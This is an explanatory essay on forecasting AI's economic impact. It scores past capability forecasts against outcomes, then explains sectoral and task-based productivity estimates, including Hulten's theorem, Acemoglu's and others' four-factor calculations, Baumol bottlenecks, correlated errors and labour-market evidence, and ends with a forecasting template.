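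AI forecasters seem to have shared a large error. In October 2026, Todd published a scoring of 18 months of forecasts, which includes the following comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
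| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests but still expected far too little. The biggest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

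Giving ranges only partly protected Todd from error. Of his five forecasts, three had outcomes that were inside his ranges or on course to be, and two, for the mathematics and programming tests, were much too low. If these were 80 per cent ranges and the questions were independent, even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. But better AI raises all these measures together, so the questions were not independent, and Todd's table is closer to evidence of one large surprise than of five separate ones.

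The error also did not extend to GDP and employment, where most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect by now. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, although it was a story. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. The story followed the dates its writers thought most likely, which were earlier than their median dates.

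Raising every new forecast of AI's abilities to correct for past errors may not make the forecasts more accurate. Kaack and colleagues tried the equivalent for energy, shifting each projection by its typical past error, and made the forecasts worse for most quantities because the errors had not kept the same direction. Todd has a better reason for expecting more progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and his forecasts improved once he gave the new one more weight. Even so, his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. A forecaster who has been too low several times in a row has good reason to raise the 90th percentile, but less reason to raise the 10th by as much.

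## How is a forecast built up from sectors and tasks?

Sectoral decomposition means forecasting each sector or task separately and then combining the results. This shows where growth would come from, which a probability distribution for national growth alone does not. The forecast can include rapid change in software and almost none in construction, so forecasters don't have to treat a mixed outcome as a special case.

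The forecaster lists the sectors and estimates three things for each: the share of its work that the technology could speed up, the share of that work that firms will have changed by a given date, and how much firms gain from the change. Multiplying the three gives the sector's overall gain. The forecaster then weights each sector's gain by the sector's size and adds the results.

Suppose that finance, law and other knowledge-intensive services make up 25 per cent of an economy, and that AI could speed up 65 per cent of their tasks but only 30 per cent of tasks elsewhere. After ten years, firms use AI for 45 per cent of the tasks it could speed up, and it makes that work 30 per cent more productive. The total gain is

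0.25 × 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.022 + 0.030 = 0.052,

or 5.2 per cent over the decade, about half a percentage point a year. The rest of the economy contributes more than the knowledge services do, because it is three times as large.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed when such a sum is legitimate. By his theorem, a productivity gain in one sector raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the gain times the sector's sales as a share of GDP. In symbols,

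growth in total factor productivity ≈ D₁g₁ + D₂g₂ + … + Dₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the gain in sector i and Dᵢ is its sales divided by GDP, known as its Domar weight. If a steel industry with sales worth 4 per cent of GDP becomes 10 per cent more productive, total factor productivity rises by 0.4 per cent.

Domar weights add up to more than 1 because the steel in a car counts in the sales of both the steelmaker and the carmaker. This double counting is correct, since cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper. If the forecaster measures each sector's gain against its value added instead of its sales, the weights are shares of GDP, as in the example above, and add up to 1.

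The theorem also applies to tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* explains that the weight of a task people do is its share of the national wage bill times labour's share of national income. But the theorem assumes competitive markets without distortions, and it is accurate only for small changes, so it works much better for a task that becomes 10 per cent cheaper than for one that becomes 90 per cent cheaper.

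### Acemoglu's four factors

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate what AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He had first circulated the estimate in 2024. It is the product of four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070.

The first is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI. It relies on Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' scores for the tasks in O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did the scoring. The 0.23 is the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate, and comes from a study of computer vision. The 0.27 is the saving in labour costs, the average of 40 per cent from an experiment on professional writing and 14 per cent from a study of customer service. The 0.57 is labour's share of the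 cost of exposed tasks.

The result is 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also expected smaller savings once AI moved on to tasks that are harder to learn. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), allowing for this lowered his figure to at most 0.55 per cent.

The 0.23 is probably the weakest of the four numbers. It applies to machines that inspect images and reflects costs at the time, while most interest in AI since 2023 has been in machines that write text and code.

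### Other answers from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the labour share but changed the other three numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068,

or 0.68 points a year. Their inputs are about 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's, which accounts for the nearly tenfold gap between the two results. Three disagreements that each look moderate become a very large one when multiplied.

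Aghion and Bunel make a good case for the 0.50. The computer-vision study estimated how the profitable share would grow as costs fell. If the cost of computing keeps falling at the recent rate of 22 per cent a year, that share reaches about half within ten years. The 0.60 is more doubtful. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

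With the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature, the task formula gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They separately estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points by assuming that AI would raise growth as much as computers did in the United States or electricity did in Europe. Karger and colleagues summarise the paper as finding 0.5 to 1.3, which omits the low end of the task formula's range and doesn't show that the 1.3 comes from the comparison with past technologies.

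*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates an exposed share of 40 per cent, while Acemoglu got 20 per cent from the same scores. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do, and had given the middle category, "50 to 90 per cent", a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task, and left the category out because he counted only tasks where it could do more than half. Arnon included it at 70 per cent. One of the largest differences between the two estimates therefore comes from how they interpreted the 0.5 score.

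Arnon also added a timetable for adoption, based on how personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread at work. AI's contribution to annual growth rises from 0.01 points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use it. By 2035 the level of output is 1.5 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, which works out to only about 0.15 points of extra growth a year over ten years.

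The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) calculates gains sector by sector and estimates that total factor productivity in the United States will rise by an extra 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. The range for output per hour is higher, at 0.4 to 0.9 points, because firms also invest more when their productivity rises. A revised version gives 0.3 to 0.9 points for total factor productivity, according to the economics blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025).

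Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) then compared countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimated that AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services but only 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. They based slow adoption on the history of electricity, medium adoption on that of computers and the internet, and fast adoption on that of mobile phones. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15 per cent of Italy's and Japan's, where adoption is also lower.

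| Estimate | Exposed share | Share of exposed work that uses AI | Gain where firms use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | 23% | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour costs | 0.68 points a year |
| Arnon | 40% of GDP | 23%, later more | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 10 to 80%, by sector | 30 to about 60% by 2034 | 30% | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year (output per hour) |
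| Filippucci and colleagues, Italy and Japan | 10 to 80%, by sector | 15 to 50% by 2034 | 30% | 0.2 to 0.8 points a year (output per hour) |

Anyone who disagrees with one of these totals can trace the disagreement to a specific number and change it. This is the method's main advantage over asking which scenario is most likely.

### Old inputs and new ones

Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD team all used exposure scores based on the language models of 2023, and most of their estimates of savings come from studies of GPT-4 or earlier models. AI models can now complete much longer tasks. A Federal Reserve (2026) table gives the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about 20 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

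Economic gains may not have grown as fast as AI's capabilities. A task already counted as exposed to AI cannot be counted again, and AI's ability to complete longer software tasks does not make a bricklayer more productive. According to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that firms were still slow to use them in production.

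Forecasters can now replace some guesses about exposure with data on actual use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they used AI for. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. A forecaster who treats exposure as a measure of adoption will therefore assign much of AI's effect to the wrong occupations and tasks, even if the national total is right.

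In November 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the work in a sample of users' conversations would have taken with and without AI. Applying Hulten's theorem to these estimates implied that if the whole economy adopted the AI of that time within ten years, annual growth in output per hour would rise by 1.8 percentage points, or growth in total factor productivity by 1.1 points. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller time savings than Claude estimated, and some found none. The estimates also leave out the time people spend correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends.

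In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year. The researchers had to decide how rare a task could be before they ignored it, and they chose the cut-off that reproduced the earlier result, so the match is not independent confirmation. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Discounting each saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task lowered the figure from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2.

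The highest estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which found in experiments with consultants, analysts and managers that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 per cent. The paper projected this forward to a productivity boost of 175 per cent on affected tasks and growth of about 20 per cent over the decade. But it used the boost in place of the cost saving in Acemoglu's calculation, and a cost saving cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 1 − 1/2.75, or about 64 per cent, of the time. Using 64 per cent instead would give growth of about 7 per cent, still ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

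### Slow sectors hold back the total

Suppose people consume software and nursing care in fixed proportions, and one unit of each takes an hour of work. If AI makes programmers four times as productive and nurses no more productive, a unit of both takes 1.25 hours instead of two, so output per hour rises by 60 per cent. Hulten's sum, with each sector weighted at one half, would predict a doubling, since 4^0.5 = 2.

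The sum is too high because the weights change. Software now takes only 20 per cent of working time, so if AI makes programmers four times as productive again, total output per hour rises by only another 18 per cent. However productive programmers become, output per hour can at most double from its starting level, because each unit of care still takes an hour.

This is Baumol's effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. As one sector's productivity rises, the sectors that do not improve take up a larger share of the economy. The example optimistically assumes that programmers can retrain as nurses. If they cannot, the country produces no more care than before, and people who want software and care in fixed proportions gain nothing from the extra software.

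Filippucci and colleagues therefore add up three effects: the direct gains in each sector, the benefit to sectors that buy the resulting cheaper products, and a deduction for Baumol's effect. The deduction is largest if the gains stay in a few knowledge-intensive services, people do not want much more of those services, and workers cannot move between sectors. It shrinks if AI combined with robots also improves manual work. Progress in robotics therefore affects how much the country gains from better software, and a forecast that treats the two separately would miss this.

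Weak-link models apply the same idea inside a job. A teacher who prepares lessons in half the time still spends as long in the classroom. How much the tasks that AI speeds up least limit the overall gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. These tasks are bottlenecks if the elasticity is below 1, while a value above 1 means workers can concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most. Anthropic calculated the gain in output per hour for several values of the elasticity.

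| Elasticity between tasks | If AI always succeeds | Allowing for AI's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bottlenecks) | 0.7 to 0.9 points a year | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1 (Hulten's sum) | 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1.5 (workers specialise) | 2.2 to 2.6 | – |

The time savings are the same in every row of the middle column, yet the largest result is more than three times the smallest. Nobody has a reliable figure for this elasticity across the whole economy, so a forecaster should show the result for several values.

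### Errors that move together

Dividing the economy into many sectors can make a forecast look more precise than it is. If wᵢ is the weight of sector i and Xᵢ is its uncertain gain, the variance of the total is

Var(Σ wᵢXᵢ) = Σ wᵢ²Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼCov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the last sum covers each pair of sectors once. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two sectors tend to exceed their forecasts together.

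If a forecast combines five sectors of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and their errors are unrelated, the total has a variance of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances of the ten pairs add 2 × 10 × 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.4 to the variance, and the standard deviation is √0.6 ≈ 0.77. With fifty sectors, the standard deviation would fall to 0.14 if the errors were unrelated, but only to 0.71 with a correlation of 0.5, because the extra detail removes almost none of the shared error. A longer list may also raise the total, since people tend to give a possibility more weight once it is split into parts.

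The task-based estimates share errors across sectors. Acemoglu and Arnon start by applying the same 23 per cent to every exposed task, so if the correct figure is 46 per cent, every sector's gain doubles.

Errors in the factors can also be correlated, because better AI can do more tasks, makes more of them profitable to automate and saves more on each. If the estimates of exposure, adoption and savings were independent, the chance that all three would exceed their 90th percentiles would be one in a thousand, and the ends of Aghion and Bunel's range, which take the lowest or highest figure for every factor, would be very unlikely. The correlation makes the high end more likely than that.

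### What a list of today's tasks leaves out

A forecaster who had used this method on electricity in 1890 would probably have badly underestimated the gains. Halving the price of power would have cut the cost of most factory products by at most about 1.5 per cent. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory, which the method would have missed because it was not one of anyone's daily tasks.

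Arnon acknowledges that his projection omits new products, new tasks and any effect of AI on innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper sets aside the most important channels, and argues that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth on its own. That figure is speculative, but the objection is fair when someone presents the sum over tasks as AI's whole effect.

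Research matters so much because it can change the growth rate permanently, while speeding up today's tasks raises output only once. If growth rises by half a percentage point for ten years and then returns to its old rate, the economy ends up about 5 per cent larger than it would have been. If the increase lasts fifty years, the economy ends up about 28 per cent larger. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to have both kinds of effect but don't estimate the size of the permanent one. They note that research has bottlenecks too, since an AI system can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to test them.

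In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) do try to measure the research channel. They attribute half of the 2 per cent average annual growth in American output per hour from 2017 to 2024 to software products and software research. This is weak evidence about recent AI, because most of the period came before ChatGPT and much of that software presumably had little to do with AI.

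A single figure for cost savings also leaves out the gains that come after a firm switches to a machine. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that if a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied. Over ten years, a 3-point gap raises the machine's productivity relative to the worker's by about a third.

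### What national figures hide

American productivity has grown faster since late 2022. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the improvement, much as six sectors had in the late 1990s. Industries that produce roughly 64 per cent of the economy's value added made no net contribution to it. Industries that used more AI tended to improve faster, but AI use explained little of the national change.

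Syverson (2026) also found a weak positive correlation between AI use and faster productivity growth across sectors. Retail improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it does not fit. A scenario called "AI revives productivity" would fit the national figure for these years but give the wrong explanation for much of it.

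Reports from firms are uneven too. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, finance chiefs said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025, but the median firm reported no gain. The average gain calculated from the same firms' revenue was only 0.6 per cent. For 2026, the reported average was 3.0 per cent and the revenue-based average was 1.8 per cent. Executives may overestimate AI's effect, or the benefit may take time to show up in revenue.

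The effects on jobs differ most clearly by age. The 13 per cent relative fall that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found applied only to young workers in the most exposed occupations. If this group held 1 per cent of all jobs, its losses would lower total employment by 0.13 per cent over nearly three years, too little to notice in the national figures. Total employment grew by 0.1 per cent in 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, but a graduate could not decide from that figure alone whether to train as a programmer.

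Arnon found a similar pattern by occupation. Jobs that AI could do entirely make up about 1 per cent of employment. The number of workers in these jobs fell sharply in 2024, to 0.75 per cent below its 2021 level. In the much larger group of jobs where AI could do 90 to 99 per cent of the work, employment growth only slowed.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results leave it uncertain whether AI caused these changes. The two researchers also found that chatbots had little effect on earnings or hours. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) takes this as a sign that savings on tasks do not translate one for one into labour-market changes. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis in which employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. They also cite work by Gimbel and colleagues that found little change in the overall mix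 of occupations.

A forecast broken down by age and occupation could, unlike a single scenario, show a loss for beginners, little change for their senior colleagues, and uncertainty about the cause of both.

### A template

A forecaster can fill in the table below once for each sector, giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles where the answer is uncertain. The finance figures are invented.

| Estimate for the sector | Example: finance | What could shift the answer in many sectors at once |
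|---|---|---|
| Share of national output | 8% | Spending moves towards sectors that improve slowly |
| Share of its work that AI could speed up by 2035 | 50, 65, 80% | Progress in AI models |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 30, 45, 60% | Regulation, recession, the price of computing |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 15, 30, 45% | AI's reliability and the time people spend checking it |
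| Change in jobs, for workers under 26 and for older workers | −20, −8, 0%; −5, 0, +4% | Demand in the whole economy |

The middle answers give finance a contribution of 0.08 × 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent of national output over the decade. A computer can estimate the range for the whole economy by drawing answers for every sector thousands of times, with high or low answers occurring together as often as the forecaster expects. New products and faster research need a separate estimate because the rows for existing sectors don't include them.
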